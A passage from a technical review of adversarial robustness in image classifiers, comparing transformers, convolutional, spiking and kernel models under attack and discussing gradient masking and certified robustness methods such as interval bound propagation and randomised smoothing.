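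The best value of β, the weight that TRADES gives to stability, also differed. Earlier work had found 5 to be best for WideResNets on CIFAR-10, while ViT-B/2 did best with 3, reaching 71.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy changed little across the values the team tried, from 2 to 6, and was lowest, at 70.69%, when β was 6. Clean accuracy fell by about two points over the same range.

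Robustness with β = 3 and β = 5 differs by only 0.33 points, although Wu and colleagues call the result with β = 3 markedly superior. That is less than the standard error of about 0.45 points for a score near 71% on 10,000 test images, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The benefit of β = 3 is clearer in clean accuracy, which was 94.35%, compared with 93.39% for β = 5.

Training data mattered far more. ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy rose to 73.5% with 80% synthetic images and 73.8% with 90%, the best mix. Results from earlier transformers trained without synthetic data are therefore weak evidence of how robust the design can be on small images.

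The next table compares networks trained on the same set of synthetic pictures for the same 2,000 epochs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Test | WRN-70-16 | ViT-B/2 | ViT-L/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 70.69% | 71.31% | 72.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.86% | 85.40% | 85.67% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.67% | 42.74% | not reported |

ViT-B/2's robust accuracy is only 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than WRN-70-16's, but it has a third of the weights, uses 56% of the computation per image, and is one to three points more accurate on clean images. The paper's headline result came from ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs, which scored 2.8 points higher than it did after 2,000 epochs. Most of the claimed 3.9-point improvement over the previous record (71.07%, from a redesigned WideResNet) is therefore due to longer training.

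WRN-94-16 is a fairer comparison. Another team trained it for 10,000 epochs in 2024, and it was still the best WideResNet on RobustBench in April 2026, at 73.71%. ViT-L/2 scores 1.26 points higher, about twice the standard error of a difference between two such scores. WRN-94-16 also had an advantage in data, with 300 million synthetic images of slightly better quality. The evidence supports the claim that transformers can match or slightly exceed WideResNets on CIFAR-10. But AutoAttack was the strongest attack used on the transformer, and nobody is known to have tried one designed for that model.

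### State space models

None of these comparisons includes a state space model. The recurrence that defines such a model gives some reason to expect different behaviour under attack. With constant A, B and C, the effect of patch s on the output at a later position t is

∂yₜ/∂xₛ = C Aᵗ⁻ˢ B

The gradient between two patches is therefore multiplied by A once for each step between them, while attention connects any two patches in a single step. With 196 patches and a single-number state, the gradient between the first and last patches is scaled by 0.14 if A is 0.99 and by about 10⁻⁹ if A is 0.9. A gradient attack could then have trouble finding useful changes far from the position used for the network's output. In Vision Mamba, B and C also depend on the picture, so an attacker can alter both a patch and how much of it enters the running summary.

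In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024), Biqing Qi and colleagues found that models made only of state space layers gained little from adversarial training. Adding attention gave a better balance between robustness and clean accuracy, but it also made the models overfit, so they were less robust on new data than on the training data. Their analysis suggests that fixed parameters limit how far training can reduce the error an attacker causes, while parameters that depend on the input can let that error grow out of control. If this holds for larger models, the gains from adversarial training on ResNets would shrink or disappear on state space models. No test at the scale of the transformer studies has settled this.

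### Attacks on patches and on attention

Some attacks change a small part of an image by any amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. These attacks might affect transformers differently, because transformers process images in patches. Bai and colleagues tested this with the Texture Patch Attack, which covers up to 10% of an image with four textured patches. After ordinary training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%.

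The 28-point gap came from the training recipe. The transformer had been trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and so resembles the attack. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding a second augmentation, RandAugment, raised it to 52.4%, above the transformer's. With ten patches instead of four, the ResNet still led by 5.6 points.

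An attacker can also target the attention mechanism. The weight that patch i gives to patch j depends on the product of patch i's query vector and patch j's key vector. An attacker who controls patch j can change its key so that many other patches attend to it, which spreads the damage across the image. Patch-Fool, which Yonggan Fu and colleagues published in 2022, does this by adding the attention weights to the loss and concentrating the perturbation on a single patch. They found transformers more vulnerable to this attack than convolutional networks, reversing the order found in the early comparisons. Variants that distributed the perturbation differently changed the ranking again.

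PGD and AutoAttack follow gradients through the attention layers, so a white-box test doesn't strictly need an attack designed for attention. But the cross-entropy and DLR losses depend only on the final scores, and a search can stall before it finds a way to redirect attention. The controlled comparisons of adversarially trained networks used only standard attacks, so they don't establish whether those attacks miss more adversarial examples on transformers than on other networks.

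Recent theory suggests that adversarial training may also suppress attention. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer with one attention layer and two classes. One patch of each input contains the signal, a vector μ that identifies the class, and the others contain noise. The result depends on τ, the limit on adversarial changes to each patch. When τ is below roughly ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, the network learns which patch to attend to. When τ is between that value and roughly ‖μ‖, the adversarial changes cancel what attention would have learned, so all patches keep nearly equal weight and the transformer becomes a linear model.

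In both ranges, given enough signal, the error under attack is at most

exp( −c · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

where d is the number of values in a patch, SNR the ratio of signal to noise and c a constant. A budget of half the signal's length cuts the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack. Real networks clearly do not collapse this far at the usual budget, since no linear model could reach ViT-L/2's 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The theory does identify something that a comparison could measure, which is how far attention departs from equal weights after adversarial training.

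Other work suggests that the families share a mechanism. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied massive activations, a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. In both ResNet-18 and vision transformers, these appeared together with robustness late in training. Setting the four largest to zero in a small vision transformer cut the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%, while setting four random activations to zero lowered it only to 38.8%. The published removal test covers only transformers, so the evidence for ResNet-18 is correlational.

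### Which gains carried over

Absolute scores were the least consistent result across studies. Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A ViT scored 38.0% in the first study and 71.3% in the second, and a WideResNet scored 44.1% and 70.7%. The networks differ in size and patch size as well as training, but each family's scores differ by at least 26 points between studies, while the two families differ by six points in the first study and less than one point in the second.

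Debenedetti and colleagues found that their light recipe also improved ConvNeXt and two other kinds of transformer, DeiT and PoolFormer. The effect of other changes varied between networks in size and sometimes in sign. Singh and colleagues tested an isotropic ConvNeXt, which helps to explain this variation. It uses convolutions like an ordinary ConvNeXt, but keeps the same resolution from the stem to the output, as a ViT does. The table gives the change in AutoAttack accuracy, in percentage points, for networks with convolutional stems.

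| Change to training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | +4.6 | +8.3 | +9.9 |
| Heavy augmentation | +5.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | +2.0 | +3.8 | +4.1 |

The isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps a constant resolution, has no attention, but its gains are close to the transformer's and far from the standard ConvNeXt's. Whether a network reduces resolution in stages therefore predicts these gains better than whether it uses convolution or attention. ResNets and VGGs reduce resolution in stages, as the standard ConvNeXt does, so an improvement measured on them is more likely to carry over to a network that does the same than to one with a constant resolution.

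## Spiking networks and other models that strain standard attacks

An attacker can compute exact gradients for convolutional networks, transformers and state space models, though those gradients are sometimes unhelpful. Spiking networks don't have exact gradients because their neurons exchange all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, over a series of time steps. This design can save energy on chips built for it. Most research on the robustness of spiking networks takes a VGG or ResNet, replaces the activation functions with spiking neurons, and tests the result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The layout stays the same, but attacks that rely on exact gradients have to be changed.

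### A neuron without a usable gradient

The usual spiking neuron keeps a running total u, its membrane potential, and fires when the total reaches a threshold V:

u[t] = τ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + input[t]

s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

The factor τ sets how much of the total carries over from one time step to the next, and a spike resets the total to zero. The network typically receives the same image at each of four to ten steps and combines its outputs over time.

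The derivative of s with respect to u is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Since the chain rule multiplies by this derivative at every layer, the gradient at the pixels is zero, and neither training nor PGD can use it. Researchers therefore use real spikes in the forward pass and replace the derivative in the backward pass with the slope of a smooth curve, called the surrogate gradient. This applies BPDA's substitution to every neuron. The table gives four common surrogates and their values for neurons at three distances from the threshold.

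| Surrogate | Value at distance d | d = 0.3 | d = 1.2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 − d, or 0 if d > 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow rectangle | 0.5 if d < 1, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide rectangle | 0.25 if d < 2, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Arctangent | 1 / (1 + (πd)²) | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The wide rectangle gives an attack information through a neuron 1.2 from its threshold, but the triangle gives none, even if the perturbation budget is large enough to make that neuron fire.

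The surrogate is used in training, but the finished network needs only its weights and the firing rule. A white-box attacker may not know which surrogate the designers used, but can choose any other. Robust accuracy measured with one surrogate is therefore an upper bound, and an attack using a different surrogate may lower it.

### One network, four surrogates

Many evaluations attack a spiking network using the same surrogate gradient used to train it. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) compared this approach with three alternatives on a spiking ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, adversarially trained with perturbations of 2/255. The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded with perturbations of 8/255.

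| Attack | Training surrogate | Firing rates | Rates and timing | Adapted to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 22.31% | 34.64% | 47.18% | 47.42% |
| PGD | 28.23% | 46.50% | 59.56% | 62.16% |
| Auto-PGD | 41.39% | 57.37% | 70.74% | 71.92% |

The second and third columns of results come from earlier attacks, RGA and HART, which compute gradients from the neurons' average firing rates, with or without the timing of spikes. The last is the team's own surrogate, a bell curve fitted to the network under attack:

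∂s/∂u ≈ exp( −(u − V − b)² / 2σ² ) / ( σ√(2π) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the membrane potentials. The team derived the curve by measuring the jump across the threshold with finite differences and averaging over normally distributed displacements of size σ. If the potentials vary widely, an attacker may be able to move them far, so the curve should be wide. Most potentials lie below the threshold and would otherwise dominate the gradient, so the team shifted the curve upwards by b = 0.5σ.

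Some success rates in the study are lower than the network's 9.35% error on unaltered pictures, so they must count only pictures that the network first labelled correctly. On that basis, changing the surrogate in Auto-PGD cuts robust accuracy from about 53% to 25%, with the same weights, loss and budget. This 28-point difference is larger than most of the gains reported in defence papers for spiking networks, so any robust accuracy measured only with the training surrogate is suspect.

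The error could have two causes. First, designers choose a training surrogate to help train the weights, so it may not give a good direction for changing pixels. Second, adversarial training computes its examples with some surrogate, so the network may learn to resist attacks that follow that surrogate's gradients but remain vulnerable to others. Testing the attack on an undefended network would not have exposed the problem, because Auto-PGD with the training surrogate succeeded on 99.67% of pictures against the ordinarily trained ResNet-18.

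No surrogate was best everywhere. On an undefended spiking VGG-11 at 2/255, PGD succeeded on 48.12% of pictures with rates and timing but only 39.20% with the adapted curve. The choice mattered most on a spiking transformer for ImageNet, where PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 99.89% of pictures with the training surrogate and 2.84% with firing rates. Firing rates had worked better than the training surrogate on the adversarially trained ResNet-18, so an evaluator who used them on the transformer for that reason would have judged an undefended network almost immune to attack.

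The team also ran Square Attack, which needs no surrogate. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 2/255, it succeeded on 44.79% of images, compared with 21.56% for Auto-PGD with the adapted curve and 4.21% for PGD with the training surrogate. These rates correspond to robust accuracies of about 50%, 71% and 87%. The team attributes PGD's weakness here to the network's training against PGD at the same budget. But a truly robust network would resist a perturbation regardless of how the attacker found it, so the gap is a sign of masking. At 8/255, PGD with the adapted curve succeeded more often than Square Attack, at 62.16% versus 56.54%.

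### An ensemble of surrogates

If different surrogates fool the network on different pictures, an evaluator can run them all and combine the results picture by picture. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, used 19 backward rules this way: five triangles, six exponential curves, five rectangles and three other approximations. Of those three, one treats each neuron as the identity, one uses average firing rates, and one replaces the spiking neurons with ReLUs.

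They applied the ensemble to two spiking VGG-16 networks with 90% of their weights removed. They adversarially trained one from scratch. For the other, they adversarially trained an ordinary VGG-16, pruned it, converted it to spiking neurons and trained it further. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255.

| Backward rule | Trained from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 85.8% | 88.8% |
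| Training surrogate | 38.8% | 54.8% |
| Best single rule | 34.3% | 50.4% |
| All 19 | 27.8% | 41.1% |

The best single surrogate was an exponential curve in both cases, and the full ensemble of 19 lowered accuracy by another six to nine points. Conversion's advantage fell only from 16.0 points with the training surrogate to 13.3 with all 19, so the absolute scores changed much more than the conclusion about the method. The ensemble requires 19 attacks instead of one, and each must backpropagate through every time step.

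The ensemble reduced the converted network's accuracy to 21.1% when it used more steps and Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Square Attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 36.3% after 5,000 queries, so this network does not show the warning sign that the ResNet-18 did.

Schmolli and colleagues also used Square Attack to compare the converted network with the ordinary one it came from, since the attack runs identically on both. After 500 queries, the ordinary network was more accurate (61.1% against 52.3%), but after 5,000 the spiking one was (36.3% against 32.7%). On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, the ordinary network did better. At 4/255, a sparse VGG-11 kept 20.1% accuracy under PGD, and its spiking version kept 9.2% under the PGD ensemble. RGA, an attack designed for spiking networks, was less effective than the ensemble. It left the spiking version with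 15.7% accuracy after ten steps, while the ensemble left it with 14.7% after one.

Some spiking networks take their input from event cameras, which record changes in brightness as ones and zeros. An attacker can then only flip an input value, but a gradient describes the effect of a much smaller change. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* uses gradients to shortlist values, tests each by flipping it, and then undoes the unnecessary flips. On an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, this attack fooled a spiking ResNet-18 on 82 of 100 pictures with fewer than 800 flips (0.24% of the input). An earlier attack that propagates gradients back to the raw event data fooled it on none within that limit.

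### Undefended networks that look robust

In *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, Luu and Luu (2026) found spiking networks that seemed to resist attack without any defence. They compared two spiking versions of ResNet. Spiking-ResNet adds the skip connection before the block's last neurons fire, so its signal must cross another threshold, while SEW-ResNet (spike-element-wise) combines the spikes after those neurons fire. The table gives results on CIFAR-100 under seven-step PGD at 8/255.

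| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet18 | 42.2% | 13.5% | 32% |
| SEW-ResNet34 | 41.8% | 13.3% | 32% |
| SEW-ResNet50 | 38.9% | 16.0% | 41% |
| Spiking-ResNet18 | 23.2% | 11.2% | 48% |
| Spiking-ResNet34 | 21.2% | 1.6% | 8% |
| Spiking-ResNet50 | 20.6% | 2.4% | 12% |

SEW-ResNet50 beats the 11.3% published for a WideResNet trained with SNN-RAT, a form of adversarial training for spiking networks, though the WideResNet has 69.3% clean accuracy. The contrast between SEW-ResNet and Spiking-ResNet holds only for the deeper networks. With 18 layers, Spiking-ResNet keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy.

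Luu and Luu attribute the apparent robustness to sparse gradients. Many entries of the SEW-ResNets' gradients are zero, partly because of max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each small window and sends the gradient back only to that value's position. When they trained SEW-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with average pooling instead, which spreads the gradient over the window, accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3% to 25.7%, while clean accuracy rose by two percentage points.

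That experiment can't distinguish robustness from gradient masking. A sparse gradient may mean that few pixels affect the answer, or that the gradient is zero for some pixels that do. The second is likely when max pooling acts on spikes. If all nine positions in a pooling window are silent, a spike at any of them would change the output, but standard software sends the gradient to only one, so the attack misses the other eight.

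Other features of the test point towards masking. The networks use phase coding, which turns each pixel value into spikes weighted like binary digits, a step with no useful derivative. The attacks were FGSM and short PGD runs, with no gradient-free attack for comparison. Luu and Luu acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced the results, but argue against masking because the size of the gradients stayed stable. However, gradients of stable size can still point in directions that don't help an attack. Their goals for future work include stronger attacks for networks whose sparse gradients make conventional attacks ineffective, which is what masking means. Running Square Attack on both pooling versions would be a quick first check.

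### Random noise as an attack

In *MPD-SGR*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested their defence with Gaussian and uniform noise, which they call a "non-gradient attack". Their spiking VGG-11 correctly classified 70.42% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images, 64.21% with uniform noise of up to 0.1 and 53.01% with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 9.03% under seven-step PGD at 8/255.

The noise was not much smaller than the PGD changes, and may have been larger. If the 0.1 applies to pixel values from 0 to 1, it is about three times 8/255. If it applies after normalisation, which divides values by a standard deviation of about 0.26, it is roughly 7/255.

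Noise does so little because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel out. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i. For small changes, the best attack with budget ε picks every sign correctly and raises the loss by ε · Σ|gᵢ|. Uniform noise with the same budget changes the loss by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation ε · √(Σgᵢ²/3). If all d slopes are the same size, the attack's effect is √(3d) times the typical effect of noise, or 96 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image.

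Testing a network with noise measures how well it tolerates accidental errors, such as those from a poor sensor. It does not test the worst case, so high accuracy under noise is almost no evidence that adversarial examples are absent.

### Training neurons away from the threshold

The defence in *MPD-SGR* aims to keep membrane potentials out of the range where the surrogate is above zero. It assumes that the potentials, measured from the threshold, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and adds to the loss the share that falls within a distance γ:

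Ω = Φ( (μ + γ)/σ ) − Φ( (μ − γ)/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With adversarial training, the method raised a spiking VGG-11 to 33.4% under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.5% for the best rival in the study, and to 22.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 17.1%.

Part of this gain could well be real, since a neuron far from its threshold takes a larger push to change. But the same training also removes the gradient that the attack relies on. Suppose training moves the mean of the potentials from −0.5 to −1.5 and raises their standard deviation from 0.5 to 1. The share of potentials where a triangle of width 1 gives a nonzero gradient then falls from 84% to 30%. If the attacker widens the triangle to 2, the share after training is 69%. Testing only with the original width would count both effects as robustness.

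Jiang and colleagues also tried computing the gradient through firing rates and went through a checklist for gradient masking, but some of the checks were lenient. Their transfer attacks came from an undefended network of the same design, and the restricted hidden space defence showed that the weakness of such attacks is little evidence against masking. As the attack budget grew, accuracy under PGD fell only to 10%, the level of random guessing, rather than to 0%, and they counted this as a pass. They also counted the random sampling check as passed on the basis of an argument, without running it.

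*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar penalty with random noise inside the neurons, so a neuron near its threshold fires with some probability instead of switching abruptly. The best result is for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The baseline is regularised adversarial training, the method behind SNN-RAT.

| PGD steps | Baseline | With the new method | Gain in points |
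|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23.90% | 54.59% | 30.69 |
| 10 | 19.81% | 47.69% | 27.88 |
| 20 | 16.24% | 38.07% | 21.83 |
| 40 | 14.18% | 33.13% | 18.95 |

Even after 40 attack steps, the new method is more than twice as accurate as the baseline, though its clean accuracy is four points lower. But the gain shrinks with every increase in steps, and accuracy was still falling when the test stopped. Without adversarial training, the method's accuracy fell from 11.67% after seven steps to 0.45% after 40.

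The gain also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100 with ordinary adversarial training, the method raised the accuracy of both the WideResNet and VGG-11 under seven-step PGD. Under 40-step PGD, it raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 6.72% to 12.91% but lowered VGG-11's from 7.52% to 6.59%.

Wang and colleagues also ran stronger attacks, averaging gradients over three draws of the noise. Under seven steps of Auto-PGD on CIFAR-100, their WideResNet scored 18.93%, compared with 14.48% for an earlier method that trains for sparse gradients. After 40 steps, the scores were 7.53% and 7.20%. In a test of the two components on VGG-11, the noise appeared to matter more than the penalty. The score under 40-step PGD was 6.9% with neither, 6.2% with the penalty alone, 9.1% with the noise alone, and 9.3% with both. But noise is also the component most likely to obstruct a gradient attack, and three draws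 are few compared with the 10 to 40 that broke earlier randomised defences. The main experiments include neither a gradient-free attack nor an ensemble of surrogates, so they do not show how much of the improvement would survive either.

### Kernel machines

A kernel machine has exact gradients but can still defeat attacks that follow them. It scores a picture x by its similarity to stored training pictures xᵢ:

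f(x) = Σ aᵢ · exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2w² )

This version uses the common Gaussian kernel, with learned weights aᵢ and a width w. Each term of the gradient contains the kernel's exponential. If the nearest training picture is 10 away and w is 0.5, its exponential is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, from November 2026, took SPSA's poor results as evidence against gradient masking, but those results can't support that conclusion for a kernel this narrow. When the exponentials round to zero, the scores are flat, so SPSA measures no slope and fails along with PGD.

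SPSA's gradient estimates are also noisy because it uses few samples. For a CIFAR-sized image, even the larger setting of 32 random directions gives an estimate whose expected squared error is 96 times the squared length of the true gradient. SPSA should therefore be less effective than a working gradient attack, so gradient masking is most likely in the one model type where it was not. An attacker could test for masking by computing adversarial examples on a copy of the machine with a wider kernel and trying them on the original.

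## Proven bounds and measures that use no attack

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a particular image alters the network's answer, so it holds against every attack within the threat model, including gradient-free attacks and ones that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a program called a verifier finds such a proof.

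The proven lower bound on robust accuracy can be close to the upper bound found by attacks. RobustBench lists a five-layer convolutional network with 32.24% proven robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so all other attacks combined could fool it on at most 40 more of the 10,000 test images. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the share for an ordinary WideResNet.

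### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to find a proof is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the calculation. Each pixel value starts as a range with its original value at the centre and a half-width of ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns centres c and half-widths r into

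c′ = Wc + b,  r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then applies to both ends of each range. If the lowest possible margin at the output is above zero, the network is robust on that picture.

An example network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. The first layer computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is m = u − v − 0.5. ReLU has no effect because neither u nor v can fall below zero within this budget.

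| Quantity | Range from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| u | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| v | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| m | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The margin equals 2x₂ − 0.5, so it never falls below 0.1 and the network is robust. IBP fails to prove this because it combines the smallest u with the largest v, which would require x₁ to be 0.5 and 0.7 at once. IBP can prove robustness only for budgets below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

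This looseness builds up from layer to layer, so IBP rarely proves anything about a network with ordinary training. Certified training adds the IBP bound to the loss, which pushes the weights towards values that keep the ranges narrow. Verifiers can also use tighter bounds, such as linear bound propagation, which writes each value as a formula in the pixels. In the example, x₁ then cancels out and the bound is exact. If a ReLU could be either on or off, a complete verifier splits the problem into the two cases and bounds each one. This eventually gives a definite answer for every picture, but the time needed can grow exponentially.

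Certified accuracy depends on how long the verifier runs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network used in most work on certified training. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved 35.49% of images robust and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 1.34%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%.

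At 2/255, the same design was proven robust on 66.04% of inputs, with 6.58% undecided, while a wider version was proven robust on 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The wider network's robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, so it is not necessarily less robust despite its lower certified score.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids calculations inside the network. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than the following ℓ2 distance can alter that answer:

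R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof bounds how much p can fall if an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the classifiers that start with probability p, the one whose probability falls most has a flat class boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

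This argument does not use layers, weights or gradients, so it applies to a VGG, a transformer or a spiking network, and gradient masking cannot affect it. The size of R does depend on how consistently the network labels noisy pictures. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applied the technique to ResNets, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16, but it certified explanations of the networks' answers rather than the answers themselves.

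In practice, p has to be estimated. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) certified a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. It used 100 noisy copies of each image to choose the label and 10,000 more to find a lower limit for p, with a 0.1% chance of error. If that limit was below one half, the classifier gave no answer. At this σ, a radius of 0.25 requires p to be at least 0.84, and a radius of 0.5 requires at least 0.977.

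The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the standard lower limit for p is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 0.95. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can move a CIFAR picture by up to 1.74 in ℓ2 distance, so this setup could not certify any picture at the usual ℓ∞ budget. Certifying one with 10,000 copies would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.54, more than half the range of a pixel value.

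The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, which needs to run the underlying network thousands of times per picture. The network on its own may be as fragile as before.

### Proven and tested accuracy at the same budget

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CNN-7 teacher network adversarially. They then trained a student of the same design to match the teacher's answers on attacked images while keeping the student's IBP bounds tight. The table compares both networks with other CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

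| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2, synthetic pictures | 95.76% | 74.97% | not reported |
| WRN-94-16, synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% | not reported |
| CNN-7, adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CNN-7, certified student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not reported | 40.39% |
| Five-layer network on RobustBench | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

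The best tested accuracy is almost 35 points above the best proven accuracy, but much of that gap comes from larger networks and millions of extra training images. The CNN-7 teacher's tested accuracy is only about six points above the CNN-7 student's proven accuracy. The student's clean accuracy, however, is almost 20 points lower than the teacher's.

The teacher's "about 0%" comes from a check in which the verifier certified none of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all pictures would still fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time. The student's two scores, by contrast, are less than a point apart. Certified training may make both attacks and proofs work better, since *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, found that networks trained this way have less fragmented loss surfaces.

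A robustness proof covers every attack within its limit, but only for one trained network. It does not show whether another architecture is robust, or even the same architecture with different weights, as the teacher and student demonstrate. Anyone who retrains, prunes or quantises a certified network needs a new proof. A proof for the ℓ∞ limit also does not settle whether the network is robust under other limits.

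Progress at this budget has been slow. Kaulen and colleagues found that the older IBP method, with better tuning, reached 35.35%, half a point below the student. They also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test pictures. The proofs remain valid for those pictures, but the certified accuracy overestimates what to expect on new ones. When they tuned on separate pictures, the results were almost always worse.

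Higher certified scores are usually for smaller perturbation budgets. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives 78.1% as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141, well below the common 0.5.

### Which network families verifiers can handle

Small convolutional networks with ReLU units are the easiest to verify, but verifiers can also handle residual networks of moderate size. The 2026 verification competition included 200 tasks on two CIFAR-100 ResNets with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. The best verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 80% of them within 100 seconds each, with 127 proofs and 33 adversarial examples. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these tasks and had already removed the pictures that a simpler method could certify, so 80% is not an estimate for all pictures.

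The competition's VGG-16 for ImageNet has 138 million weights but appears in only 18 tasks, some of which let the attacker change a single pixel. The competition's two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, about a thousandth as many as ViT-B/16. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make proofs easier, and set the budget at 1/255. The two transformers label only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, so proofs about them are weak evidence about the transformers that people use. None of the image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe is a state space model or a spiking network.

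Another approach builds the proof into the architecture. In a 1-Lipschitz network, changing the picture by ε moves each logit by at most ε, so any picture with a margin above 2ε is certified without a search. SortNet works this way, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Transformers are hard to certify with Lipschitz bounds. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that standard self-attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs, because it multiplies inputs together and its slope grows with their size. *LipShiFT* (2025) avoids the problem by replacing attention with a fixed shift operation. The resulting network can be certified, but it lacks the component that distinguishes transformers from other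 networks.

The position of the noise inside a transformer also matters. The study of differential privacy adapted PixelDP, an older certification method that adds noise inside the network. Noise added just after the network turns patches into vectors behaved as the theory predicts. When the noise was added after an attention block, the method certified nothing, and accuracy stayed the same at every noise level because the network had learned during training to cancel the noise.

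Verifiers have bugs too. In the competition's regular track, α,β-CROWN had one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Vibecheck, which two researchers wrote with Claude in two months, came second and had no such answers. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so an image very close to a class boundary can have a valid proof and still get the wrong label in practice.

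### CLEVER

Some measures run no attack and prove nothing. CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng, Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, estimates the distance from a picture to the nearest adversarial example:

distance ≈ min over i ≠ y: ( z_y − z_i ) / Lᵢ

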